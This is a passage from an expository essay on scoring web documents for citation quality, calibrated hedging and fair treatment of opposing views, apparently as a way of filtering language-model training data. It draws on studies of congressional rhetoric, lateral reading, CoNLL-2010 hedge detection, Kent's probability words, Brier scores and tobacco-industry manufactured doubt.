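| Tagged "citation needed" by Wikipedia editors | 58.7% | 74.8% (Llama 70B) | 70.1% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 48.0% (Mistral Small) | 61.0% |
| Contains a person's name | 51.7% | 41.3% (Llama 70B) | 51.2% |

Ando and Harada attribute the first row to training data, in which Wikipedia's "citation needed" tags are common, and treat it as an error to correct. But the tag means that an editor thought the sentence needed a source, so a model that picks these sentences more often than the public does may just be matching the editors' judgment. Human preferences are also an imperfect standard here. People chose unclear sentences over ones with missing details 58% of the time, though a citation doesn't make an unclear sentence clearer. It is more worrying that some models neglect numbers,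 because a wrong figure can look correct.

### The evidence-minus-intuition score

Another method measures how closely a text's vocabulary resembles the language of evidence, regardless of individual citations. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) did this for about 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They compiled lists of 49 evidence words, such as "fact", "proof" and "data", and 35 intuition words, such as "believe", "guess" and "feeling".

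They then used Word2Vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300, called an embedding. The program learns the numbers from the speeches, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Averaging the embeddings of the evidence words gives a single vector *E*, and averaging the intuition words gives *I*. The average of a speech's own content words gives a vector *s*. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

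cos(*s*, *E*) = (*s* · *E*) ÷ (|*s*| × |*E*|)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Aroyehun and colleagues adjusted the similarities for the length of the speech, put both on a common scale (written *z* below) and subtracted:

EMI = *z*(cos(*s*, *E*)) − *z*(cos(*s*, *I*))

A positive score means that the speech leans towards the evidence vocabulary, relative to the whole collection. A speech can score positively without containing any of the 49 words. For example, "tabulated" isn't on the list, but it probably occurs in similar contexts to words that are.

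The average score was fairly stable until the 1940s, rose to a peak in 1975–76 and then fell to its lowest level on record. The trend was much the same for both parties. The decline coincided with growing polarization and income inequality, although the study can't show that one caused another.

To validate the score, 156 people rated how far 592 passages relied on evidence or intuition. Given one passage that people considered evidence-based and one they considered intuition-based, the first has the higher score about 79% of the time. This figure ranged from 60% to 94% across decades. *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, 2026) combines embeddings with ratings from three small language models, which raises the 79% to 82.5%, and applies the new version to several other countries' parliaments. *German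 parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) uses a German translation of the original word lists, which 47 German speakers helped to check.

These validations show that the score matches people's impressions of a passage. The raters weren't asked to check any facts, and Aroyehun and colleagues say they measure how politicians express the pursuit of truth, not whether their statements are true. Sample speeches in the study's 2024 preprint, *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches* (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues), clearly illustrate this difference. In one high-scoring passage, the speaker asks to hear again how a table is laid out, and in another, the speaker promises to give some figures later.

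The word lists would cause further problems in a training-data scorer. "Suggest" and "doubt" are both intuition words, so a scientist who carefully writes that the results suggest a benefit gets a slightly lower score. "Mislead", "fake" and "propaganda" are on the same list, which lowers the score of anyone exposing a false claim. "Truth" and "real" count as evidence words, even though people making baseless claims use them too. Averaging also discards word order, and changing 45 injuries to 58 would barely affect the score. Many of these errors may cancel out when the scores are used to track a parliament over a century, but a developer choosing individual documents can't rely on that.

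### Hard cases

A mathematical proof may cite no sources, because its evidence is the reasoning on the page, and a reader who can follow the steps doesn't need another source. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes research in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author because the name would only distract them from the text. A scorer that looks for a source first would give the proof no credit. It should instead treat fully stated reasons as passing the first three rungs, then check whether they support the conclusion.

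In first-hand testimony, the writer is also the source. Suppose a nurse writes that she saw a colleague give three patients the wrong dose. Asking her for a footnote would make no sense. If she gives her name, the ward and the date, other people can confirm or contradict her. Her account is then good evidence of what happened, but poor evidence that hospitals often make this mistake. An anonymous version would be harder to check but not worthless, since whistleblowers have good reasons to hide their names.

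Each of the forty irrelevant references in the antacid manufacturer's brochure passes the first three rungs. A scorer can catch crude cases from the titles alone, because a paper on packaging can't show that a tablet cures ulcers. But if the brochure cited a study that tested the tablet and found no cure, the scorer would have to read the study to catch the problem.

Quoting a real source for something it doesn't show is harder to detect. Wineburg and McGrew describe a complaint by Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, that the American College of Pediatricians, a small, socially conservative group of doctors, had taken language from his book out of context. A program that checked only whether the quoted words appeared in the book would approve such a citation. To catch the misuse, it would have to read the surrounding pages and compare their meaning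 with how the writer uses the quotation.

Writers can also offer an expert's title in place of evidence. The codebook from Fettach and De Bie contrasts two invented reports about baby formula. In the first, Dr Helena Marsh, "a leading nutrition expert", warns that chemical changes are "potentially devastating". In the second, she reports that her study of 4,200 participants linked the modified compound to a 12% increase in adverse outcomes. Only the second includes evidence that readers can check. Expert opinion is still some evidence, and most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a trial. It is weakest when the expert is speaking outside their field or makes a surprising claim without giving reasons.

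### Why fact-checkers leave the page

A serious objection to scoring citations at all is that a page's author controls everything a scorer reads if it reads only that page. Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. One task compared articles about school bullying from the American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, and the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often considered both reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

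Seven of the historians commented on the references under the College's article, and one said that they were all to professional journals. But four of the ten references were to other sources, including an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group. The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and searched for information about the organisation in new browser tabs, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

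In another task, a website about the minimum wage linked to the *New York Times* and described its parent organisation as a nonprofit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the website and the organisation. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, in about three and a half minutes on average, as did six historians and 40% of the students.

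Reference lists are easy to produce, and if they can fool historians with doctorates, they can also fool a classifier. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), successive rounds of refinement made deceptive evidence for false claims more convincing. Over five rounds, the share of items that named a source rose from 0.8% to 28.2%, and the share that gave a time rose from 3.8% to 45.8%. The items also more than doubled in length, which left more room for such details.

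The lateral reading study used sites that looked more trustworthy than they were, so it doesn't show how often references mislead. Its fact-checkers also found out who was behind a page, which is a different skill from checking citations, because a lobbying group can cite a sound study correctly and a respected institution can misquote one. Scoring pages by their publisher would be unfair to careful but unknown writers.

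The historians' habits also make more sense for the scholarly work they usually read. MiddleWeb's book review *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg's explanation that overlapping safeguards keep citation honest in scholarly publishing, while unfamiliar websites have none. References should therefore be a better sign of quality in an archive of journals than on the open web, and a developer could weight them differently in the two collections.

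### What it costs to follow the references

A scorer can also follow links and compare claims with their sources, but the number of pages makes this difficult. If each of the 9.7 billion web documents in the deduplicated *Olmo 3* collection had ten references, testing every link at 10,000 a second would take about 16 weeks and show only whether the links worked. To find out whether a source supports a claim, a model has to read both. At 5,000 tokens per reference, that comes to 485 trillion tokens, more than 80 times the amount of text used to pretrain *Olmo 3*. Reading a token takes less compute than training on it, but the difference is too small to make this practical.

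Developers could check only the documents they plan to repeat. If a score that takes little compute picked out the top 5% and a model checked five references in each document, the model would read about 12 trillion tokens. This is still twice the length of the pretraining text, so developers would probably have to check fewer documents or use a small model.

Checking a few references per page works well against the worst offenders. If a share *f* of a page's references are bad, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is roughly

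1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

One check is enough for the brochure, where every reference is bad. Five random checks would find a bad reference about 97% of the time on a page where half are bad, but only 41% of the time on a page where a tenth are bad. They would usually miss the single unsupported claim that readers should stop taking their medicine, so a scorer should check the most consequential claims first.

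Some references cannot be checked because the link is dead, the article is behind a paywall or the source is a printed book. These need their own category, or old pages would score lower just because their links have died. Developers could also check a small sample thoroughly and train an annotator model to predict the results from the page alone. This would take much less work than checking every page, but the annotator could learn only which visible features tend to accompany sound citations, so it would still give high scores to bad citations that imitate those features well.

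Even with the source open, a scorer has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' ability to judge evidence for biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related experimental results and estimated the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about three times in four. But their probabilities were generally too low and, measured by squared error, no more accurate than answering 50% every time. They also tended to change their estimates too much in response to a single result.

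A scorer mostly needs to rank evidence, so the poor probabilities matter less than the ranking mistakes. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model on the task and raised its ranking accuracy to 82%. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not carry over. A scorer for a whole corpus would have to judge evidence in far more fields, and may need training examples from many of them.

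## Hedging and calibrated wording

A writer can cite sound evidence and still understate or overstate what it shows. The letter about speed limits overstated its evidence with "undoubtedly". Software is fairly good at finding words that express certainty or doubt, but working out how much certainty they express is harder, and judging whether the evidence justifies it is harder still.

### Hedges and boosters

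A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps", "suggests" or "probably". A booster, such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly", strengthens it. The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1972 with a broader meaning. He argued that categories have vague edges, so membership is a matter of degree, and that hedges make things fuzzier or less fuzzy, as summarised in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026). In "A penguin is sort of a bird", the phrase "sort of" is a hedge in this sense, but it describes how well penguins fit the category and expresses no doubt about them. Ken Hyland, a linguist who studies academic writing, later treated hedges and boosters as a pair, in which hedges leave readers room to disagree and boosters close it off.

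Many hedges have nothing to do with doubt about a claim:

| Sentence | Why the writer hedges |
|---|---|
| "The tablet may reduce stomach pain." | The evidence leaves real doubt |
| "You may have misread page 12." | Politeness: the writer is sure of the mistake |
| "About 250 people took part." | Vagueness: the exact number doesn't matter here |
| "The treasurer allegedly took the money." | Legal self-protection: the newspaper could face a libel claim, even if its reporter has seen the bank records |

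*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why people hedge. Speakers hedge more with a boss or teacher than with an equal, and more when a mistake would have serious consequences. They also hedge to protect their own credibility. Confident speakers persuade people at first, but if they turn out to be wrong, they lose more trust than speakers who hedged. A count of hedges therefore partly reflects who the reader is and what the writer stands to lose.

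Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to separate genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed hesitancy", meaning phrases that sound uncertain but don't tie the doubt to any evidence or degree of likelihood. For example, an essay might end by calling its subject "an open question" without showing why it is open. Bakhshi had a language model label 225 argumentative texts, written in equal numbers by human experts, other people and language models. Performed hesitancy appeared about 11 times per 100 sentences in the machine-written texts and 6 times in each human group. Bakhshi had instructed the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and thinks this probably reduced their performed hesitancy, so the gap may be wider in ordinary machine-written text. Bakhshi did not formally check the labels against human coders.

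People can make a similar distinction fairly consistently when they can see the reasoning. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two raters read 100 records of models' reasoning about personal disputes and judged whether each model had seriously reconsidered its verdict or only hedged on the surface. They agreed in 89.5% of cases (kappa = 0.77). Raters have less evidence to judge from on most web pages, which contain the writer's conclusions but not the thinking that led to them.

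### How likely is "probably"?

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's policy staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, and the chairman had assumed a much lower one. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

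Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by drawing up a scale. They first assigned numbers to 11 phrases, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence analysts usually had. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "barely possible".

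Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), in *Perception of Probability Words*, asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, what similar phrases meant to them:

| Phrase | Kent's scale | Survey median | Middle half of survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95% | 90–98% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 70% | 60–75% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | 50% | 50–50% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | 25% | 15–30% |

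Respondents gave the same answers for "probably" as for "probable", with a quarter putting it at 60% or lower and another quarter at 75% or higher. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, Wark likewise found that intelligence staff generally agreed about "probable" but disagreed widely about many other expressions.

"Possible" is much less informative. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski, 2026) describes an online quiz on 19 such phrases, taken by more than 5,000 people. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in British intelligence reports. Asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, people split almost evenly.

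Readers don't necessarily interpret probability words as an official scale defines them. Fagen-Ulmschneider describes an earlier study of 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale but didn't follow it when they interpreted sentences about a Soviet invasion. Some of Kent's colleagues thought the numbers gave language a false precision. According to a later editorial note to Kent's essay, the attempt to quantify these judgments did not prevail.

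How people interpret a hedge also depends on what it describes. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Interpretations also differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to rate machine-written answers. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain answers higher than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain answers lower. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were few raters and the phrases weren't exact translations of one another, but the differences are a reason not to apply an English scale to a multilingual corpus.

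A scorer can treat "probably" as a range of about 60% to 75%, but it can't assign a useful number to "possible". Percentages are clearer, though writers usually round them. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, 86% of answers ended in 0 or 5.

### Word lists and their rules

The simplest way to detect hedges is to search for words on a list. In the sentence "It is not certain that the tablet works, but approval in May is almost certain," a program that ignored capital letters would count "certain" twice as a booster and "may" once as a hedge. But "not certain" expresses strong doubt, "almost certain" expresses a confident prediction, and "May" is a month.

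Ulmer and colleagues use rules to prevent some of these errors. Their program doesn't count a short marker inside a longer one, so "almost certain" isn't also counted as "certain", and "impossible" isn't also counted as "possible". It also subtracts negated forms, and "not certain" has its own entry among the weakeners. But the rules don't account for how a word is used in a sentence. "Will" and "evidence" are both on the list of strengtheners, so "We will collect more evidence" is counted as having two signs of confidence.

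Lists also differ. Ulmer and colleagues count "likely" and "probable" as strengtheners, while most researchers call them hedges. Either choice is defensible, because "it is probable" is firmer than "it is possible" but weaker than a flat statement. A scorer should use the strength of each marker rather than sort markers into two groups.

Many studies reduce the counts to one number. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, calculate

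net stance = 100 × (confidence markers − uncertainty markers) ÷ words

A 300-word text with two uses of "clearly" and five of "perhaps" scores −1. A text with no markers and a text with ten of each kind both score 0. The score therefore doesn't show whether the doubt and confidence are attached to the right claims, which is what calibration depends on.

Counting hedges can also exaggerate the doubt in a single claim. Kent noticed that "we believe it likely" contains two expressions that each mean about 75%. Multiplying them would give 56%, but the writer almost never intends that. Kent took the odds from "likely" and ignored "we believe", which writers add out of modesty.

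### The CoNLL-2010 competition and weasel words

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition that helped move researchers from lists to trained detectors. Two linguists marked the hedges in thousands of sentences from biology papers, a chief annotator resolved their disagreements, and 23 teams built programs to reproduce the labels. The aim was to keep fact-collecting software from recording speculation as established knowledge.

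One of the examples reads "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The phrase "raises the question of" is a hedge, although neither "raises" nor "question" is one by itself. The hedge applies only to the diagnosis of cystitis, because the scan did show thickening. The part of a sentence that a hedge applies to is called its scope. A calibration scorer needs to identify the scope because one sentence can contain both a firm claim and a doubtful one. The best system achieved an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 at finding uncertain sentences, but the best score was only 57.3 when systems had to mark the hedge and its exact scope. Current language models would probably do much better at both tasks.

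The competition also included sentences from Wikipedia, where hedging counted as a fault. Wikipedia editors attach "weasel" tags to wording that sounds important but is vague or evasive, such as "Some people claim that this results in a better taste." The reader can't tell who these people are, how many there are or whether they have any evidence. Farkas and colleagues used the tags to choose paragraphs, then had annotators mark the weasel words in them.

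Farkas and colleagues' list of typical weasel words includes "may", "possible", "probable", "suggest", "indicate" and "appear", all of which are also on their list of hedges in biology. A biologist who writes that results "suggest" an effect is being properly cautious, but an encyclopedia contributor who writes "evidence suggests" without a source gives readers no reason to believe the claim. The weasel list also includes the boosters "clearly" and "obviously". With both hedges and boosters, the fault is missing support. Farkas and colleagues acknowledge that any of these words can be justified in context.

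Kent had made the same complaint about intelligence reports in a section titled "The Lurking Weasel". Analysts who wrote that something "appears" or "seems" to be true rarely said to whom it appeared so, or why. Kent objected most to "reportedly", because reports range from nearly certain truth to nearly certain nonsense.

Weasel words were much harder to detect than hedges in biology. The best system scored 60.2 and found only about half of the sentences that annotators had marked. One team raised its score on Wikipedia from 47.0 to 58.7 by adding the biology sentences to its training data, presumably because the detector learned the words that weasel wording and good hedging share, not the difference between them. This is a problem for anyone scoring epistemic virtues, who needs to penalize weasel words but not good hedging. To distinguish the two, a scorer has to look for the source or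 reason behind the hedge.

### How certain a sentence sounds

Writers can express doubt without using any standard hedge. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." The sentence contains none of the hedges on their list, yet it expresses strong doubt about whether the relationship is causal.

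Trained annotators rated how certain each scientific finding sounded on a six-point scale, using sentences from news stories and paper abstracts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, well above the values for argument quality in the Wachsmuth taxonomy, so people seem to agree better on how confident a sentence sounds than on how good an argument is. The number of hedges in a finding correlated at 0.55 with its rated certainty, so hedge counts account for about 30% of the variation in ratings.

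Pei and Jurgens also classified uncertainty by the part of a finding it applied to. "Approximately 250 individuals" expresses uncertainty about a number, "possibly associated" about a probability, and "we suspect" about the authors' own interpretation. The other categories cover the size of an effect, the conditions under which a finding holds, and recommendations about what to do next. Uncertainty about a probability or a recommendation made the whole sentence sound much less certain to readers, while uncertainty about a number or the size of an effect made little difference. Counting hedges misses this difference because it gives "approximately" and "possibly" the same weight.

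Pei and Jurgens trained a language model on these ratings, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with people's scores on a random sample of findings. A simple model that used only the frequency of each hedge word had a correlation of −0.02, largely because most findings contain no hedges. The trained model is a better starting point for a calibration scorer, but it only predicts how certain a sentence sounds and has no information about how certain it should sound.

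### News, papers, forums and books

Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequencies of common hedging markers varied with the kind of text. They searched 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old works.

Percentages showed the same pattern. The figure 100% was unusually common in news articles, where it often came from people saying they were completely certain. Books and Reddit comments used 50% much more often than scientific papers did. About 79% of whole-number percentages never appeared in the books.

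These are counts of words, so they don't show which kind of text is best calibrated. Even the overall rate of hedging is hard to compare across studies. In the CoNLL-2010 test data, 16% of sentences from biology papers contained a hedge, and 23% of Wikipedia sentences contained a weasel word. But the organisers chose many of the Wikipedia paragraphs because they contained weasel words, so 23% is not a normal rate for an encyclopedia.

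Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with sentences about them in news stories, then used their model to score how certain each version sounded. The news versions sounded less certain on average, contrary to the common complaint that journalists strip out scientists' caveats. One reason may be that journalists replace exact figures with words such as "roughly". Pei and Jurgens selected news sentences by verbs such as "find" and "conclude", so they would have missed many headlines, where exaggeration does the most damage.

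Pei and Jurgens also found that abstracts in less influential journals sounded more certain than those in more influential ones. They suggest that stricter reviewers make authors word their claims more precisely. More influential journals may also publish newer and riskier findings, which deserve more doubt.

If developers scored pages higher for hedging, they would mostly change the mixture of genres in the training data. A paper full of routine caveats could outrank a forum post whose author hedged only the one claim that needed it. Ranking documents within topics, as the *Olmo 3* pipeline does, wouldn't solve this, because pages on a single health topic can include papers, news stories and forum threads. A scorer would have to compare forum posts only with other forum posts, or judge hedges against the evidence on the page.

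### Scoring twenty claims

To check whether claims worded "probably" come true as often as the word implies, a scorer needs numbers for the wording and a record of which claims were true. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines the two:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of claims, *pᵢ* is the stated probability of claim *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Assigning every claim a probability of 50% gives a score of 0.25.

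Suppose two writers make the same twenty claims, of which seventeen are true. We take "probably" to mean a probability of 0.7 and a flat statement to mean 1.0. Writer A marks ten claims "probably", of which seven are true, and states the other ten flatly, all of which are true. Writer B marks all twenty "probably".

In text A, each true "probably" adds a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, each false one adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and the flat statements add nothing. The score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 20 = 0.105. Text B has twice as many hedges, with seventeen true claims and three false ones, and its score is worse, at (17 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 20 = 0.15.

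Two other ways of wording the same claims help to explain the difference:

| Wording of the twenty claims | Hedges | Stated confidence compared with share true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten "probably", ten flat | 10 | Equal in both groups | 0.105 |
| B: all "probably" (0.7) | 20 | 15 points too low | 0.150 |
| All stated flatly (1.0) | 0 | 15 points too high | 0.150 |
| All given as "85% likely" | 20 | Equal | 0.1275 |

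Hedging everything scores exactly as badly here as hedging nothing. The last row is perfectly calibrated, since 85% of the claims are true, yet it scores worse than text A because the reader can't tell the safe claims from the doubtful ones. Half of the gap between A and B comes from B's underconfidence and half from its failure to separate the claims. A's ranking above B doesn't depend on reading "probably" as 0.7, because the two texts differ only in how they word ten true claims, and any doubt B expresses about them worsens its score.

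### What a single document can show

In the example, we know whether each of the twenty claims is true, but a scorer seldom does. Many claims on web pages are never settled, and others would take an expert hours to check. Even with the answers, one document usually contains too few claims to show whether its wording is calibrated. A writer whose "probably" is right 70% of the time will still get five or fewer out of ten right about 15% of the time. A writer who is right only half the time will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Claims in the same document may also rely on one study, so that they are likely to be right or wrong together, and ten of them can then provide only as much evidence as one.

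Pooling claims from one author or website helps. With 100 independent claims worded "probably", a calibrated writer would usually have between 61 and 79 true. This works best for people who make many forecasts. A scorer can compare old predictions about elections, prices or the weather with what happened, if it can establish when the writer made them. It should also compare writers on similar questions, because easy predictions, such as that July will be warmer than January, earn excellent Brier scores. Most documents contain no such forecasts, so their wording needs another test.

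A scorer can check whether the hedging varies with the evidence on the page. If a health article cites a large trial for one treatment and a single patient's story for another, the writer should sound more confident about the first. The scorer could rate the evidence for each claim, estimate how certain each sentence sounds with a model like the one Pei and Jurgens trained, and check whether the two rise together. Text B would fail this test if some of its claims had much better support than others, because its wording never changes. But a writer who overstates every claim by the same amount would pass, and the test can't be used on a page where all the evidence is equally strong.

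A careful writer may also say what would change the conclusion, as in "We would withdraw this advice if a larger trial found no benefit." Readers then know what the advice depends on and what to look for. A condition is less helpful when the writer doesn't indicate how likely it is. Kent admits that intelligence analysts, pressed for estimates they couldn't make, sometimes wrote that a situation would probably continue "but only if" several conditions held, and then didn't estimate how likely any of them were.

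Hedging that looks admirable can still score low on all of these checks. People also often prefer confident wording, so developers who use human ratings of general quality may penalize warranted doubt.

### Manufactured doubt about tobacco

Tobacco companies showed how much harm politely worded doubt can do. In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the major American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof against cigarettes. They also promised to pay for more research. The industry continued to call the question open after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The cigarette company Brown & Williamson explained why in a 1969 memo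 that called doubt "our product."

The 1954 statement would score well on a count of hedges because it mentions possible causes, notes that experts disagree and calls for research. Its position would do badly under the Brier score, which gives a penalty of 0.25 for assigning a 50% chance to the true claim that smoking causes lung cancer, compared with 0.0025 for assigning 95%. Too much doubt is the same kind of error as too much confidence, and it can be just as dangerous when lives are at stake.

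The companies also applied doubt selectively in the statement. They demanded proof that cigarettes were harmful, but wrote of their own products, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." On Kent's scale, "we believe" means a probability of about 75%. From the text alone, a scorer could detect that a writer hedges every claim on one side and few on the other, and that the companies asked for more research without saying what result would persuade them.

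Neither sign is conclusive, because honest writers hedge unevenly when the evidence is uneven. A doctor who said in 1975 that nobody had proved that acid was the main cause of stomach ulcers would have sounded much like a tobacco spokesman, but would have been right. The scorer needs to know what the evidence was when the writer published. "No proof" was already a misleading summary of the research on smoking in 1954, and nearly the same wording was indefensible by 1969.

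## Fair treatment of opposing views

The letter about speed limits mentions drivers who complain about longer journeys, but only to call them impatient, so readers never learn whether opponents of the limit have a better argument.

### Four levels of fairness

A writer can mention that an opposing view exists, state it accurately, state it in its strongest form, and answer it or concede what is right in it. A supporter of the 20 mph limit might write these sentences at each level:

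| Level | Sentence about opponents | What a scorer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | "Some residents oppose the lower limit." | Only what is on the page |
| Stated accurately | "Opponents say that journeys would take longer and that many drivers would ignore the limit." | What opponents say |
| Strongest form | "Opponents point out that traffic slows by only about 1 mph where towns just change the signs. They would rather spend the money on our two worst junctions." | The best arguments opponents make |
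| Answered or conceded | "They are right that signs alone do little, so the council should also build speed bumps near the schools." | Whether the reply is sound |

A text has to reach these levels in order, because a good answer to a distorted objection doesn't answer the real one. At the last level, conceding a point earns as much credit as rebutting it, which isn't true under global sufficiency.

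A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easy to knock down. This one would fool a keyword count:

> Admittedly, critics argue that getting to work two minutes sooner matters more than children's lives. However, most parents would disagree.

The passage contains "admittedly", "critics argue that" and "however", and it includes a reply. A program that counted such phrases would rate it above every sentence in the table. But no opponent of the limit would accept its description of their view, so the passage does not get past the first level.

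Some unfair treatment is harder to spot. The writer could accurately quote a resident who calls all speed limits tyranny but ignore the people worried about junctions. Writers can also improve an opposing argument so much that nobody holds it, in which case their reply doesn't address their real opponents. The strongest form of a view should therefore mean the best argument its informed supporters actually make.

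### Detecting a missing side

Most automated work has addressed the first level. *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) used 402 essays in which annotators had marked each argument as supporting or opposing the author's position. Of these essays, 62.4% contained no opposing argument. Annotators agreed on this (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 on 80 essays) far more than raters had on global sufficiency.

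A program that always answered "no opposing argument" would be right 62.4% of the time. A simple rule that looked for "Admittedly" or "argue that" was right 71.1% of the time, and the best trained classifier reached 75.6%. Human annotators agreed with each other on 90% of the essays. When Stab and Gurevych examined the essays that their system always got wrong, they found 29 whose opposing arguments had no words that signalled them. Another 14 had no opposing arguments, but most of these essays used words such as "but" in another sense. Current language models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. Even a perfect detector would still count the straw man about children's lives as an opposing argument.

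Writers on the web seem to ignore opposing views even more often. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports that 85% of the documents studied did not consider an opposing side. Only 8% presented an opposing argument, and 4% answered it. Another 4% were neutral overall and gave arguments for both sides.

Annotators divided each essay in the PERSUADE corpus into parts and labelled opposing views separately from replies to them. The corpus contains more than 25,000 essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18, according to *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*. The Learning Agency's *Competition Data* defines a "counterclaim" as a claim that refutes another claim or gives a reason against the writer's position, and a "rebuttal" as a claim that refutes a counterclaim. A developer could use these labels to train a model to detect both. However,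 the labels don't show whether an essay represents the opposing view fairly, so an essay that presents a straw man and then refutes it would receive both labels.

Developers who combine such collections also need to check the terminology. In the study of web documents, "rebuttal" means the opponent's argument and "refutation" means the author's reply, so "rebuttal" means nearly the opposite of what it does in PERSUADE. Categories can also overlap within a single scheme. In *Argumentation Features and Essay Quality*, Crossley cites research in which the same student sentence could count as part of a claim, a qualifier or a rebuttal under the widely used labels devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

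### Integrative complexity

Psychologists have a measure that looks at how a writer connects different views. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock developed integrative complexity in the 1970s, partly to study diplomatic messages before wars. It has two components. Differentiation means recognising more than one perspective or aspect of an issue, and integration means explaining how they relate, for example through a trade-off. Trained coders score each paragraph from 1 to 7, using the even numbers for cases in between:

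| Score | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No differentiation | "Slower traffic is safer, so the limit should be 20 mph." |
| 3 | Differentiation, no integration | "A 20 mph limit would prevent injuries. It would also make journeys longer." |
| 5 | Differentiation and some integration | "On busy shopping streets a low limit prevents many injuries for each minute drivers lose, and on empty roads it prevents few, so the right limit depends on the road." |
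| 7 | Several connections within a wider framework | "Limits affect how people travel, and how people travel affects which limits make sense. The council should plan streets, buses and speed limits together and review them as habits change." |

Coding by hand is slow, so Lucian Conway and colleagues published an automated version in 2014 that scores words and phrases that tend to accompany complex reasoning. It can process large collections but has the same weakness as other word lists. A language model given the coding manual could assess the structure of the reasoning directly.

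The bigger difficulty is that people who code for integrative complexity deliberately ignore whether a paragraph is true or right. In 1994, Tetlock and two colleagues scored American politicians and writers on slavery before the Civil War. Moderates, who would tolerate slavery where it existed, wrote with more integrative complexity than either abolitionists or slavery's most committed defenders. A scorer that rewarded complexity would have rated the moderates above the abolitionists.

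Scoring the four levels wouldn't have this effect. A long section of the abolitionist Theodore Weld's *American Slavery As It Is* (1839) sets out objections from slavery's defenders, such as the claim that owners treated slaves well, and answers them with evidence from sources that include Southern newspapers. Weld concedes almost nothing, but a writer who states opponents' arguments accurately and refutes them can be entirely fair.

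### The ideological Turing test

One can check whether a writer has stated a view accurately by asking the people who hold it. The economist Bryan Caplan turned this idea into a test in 2011, in reply to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals understood conservatives better than conservatives understood them. Caplan called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

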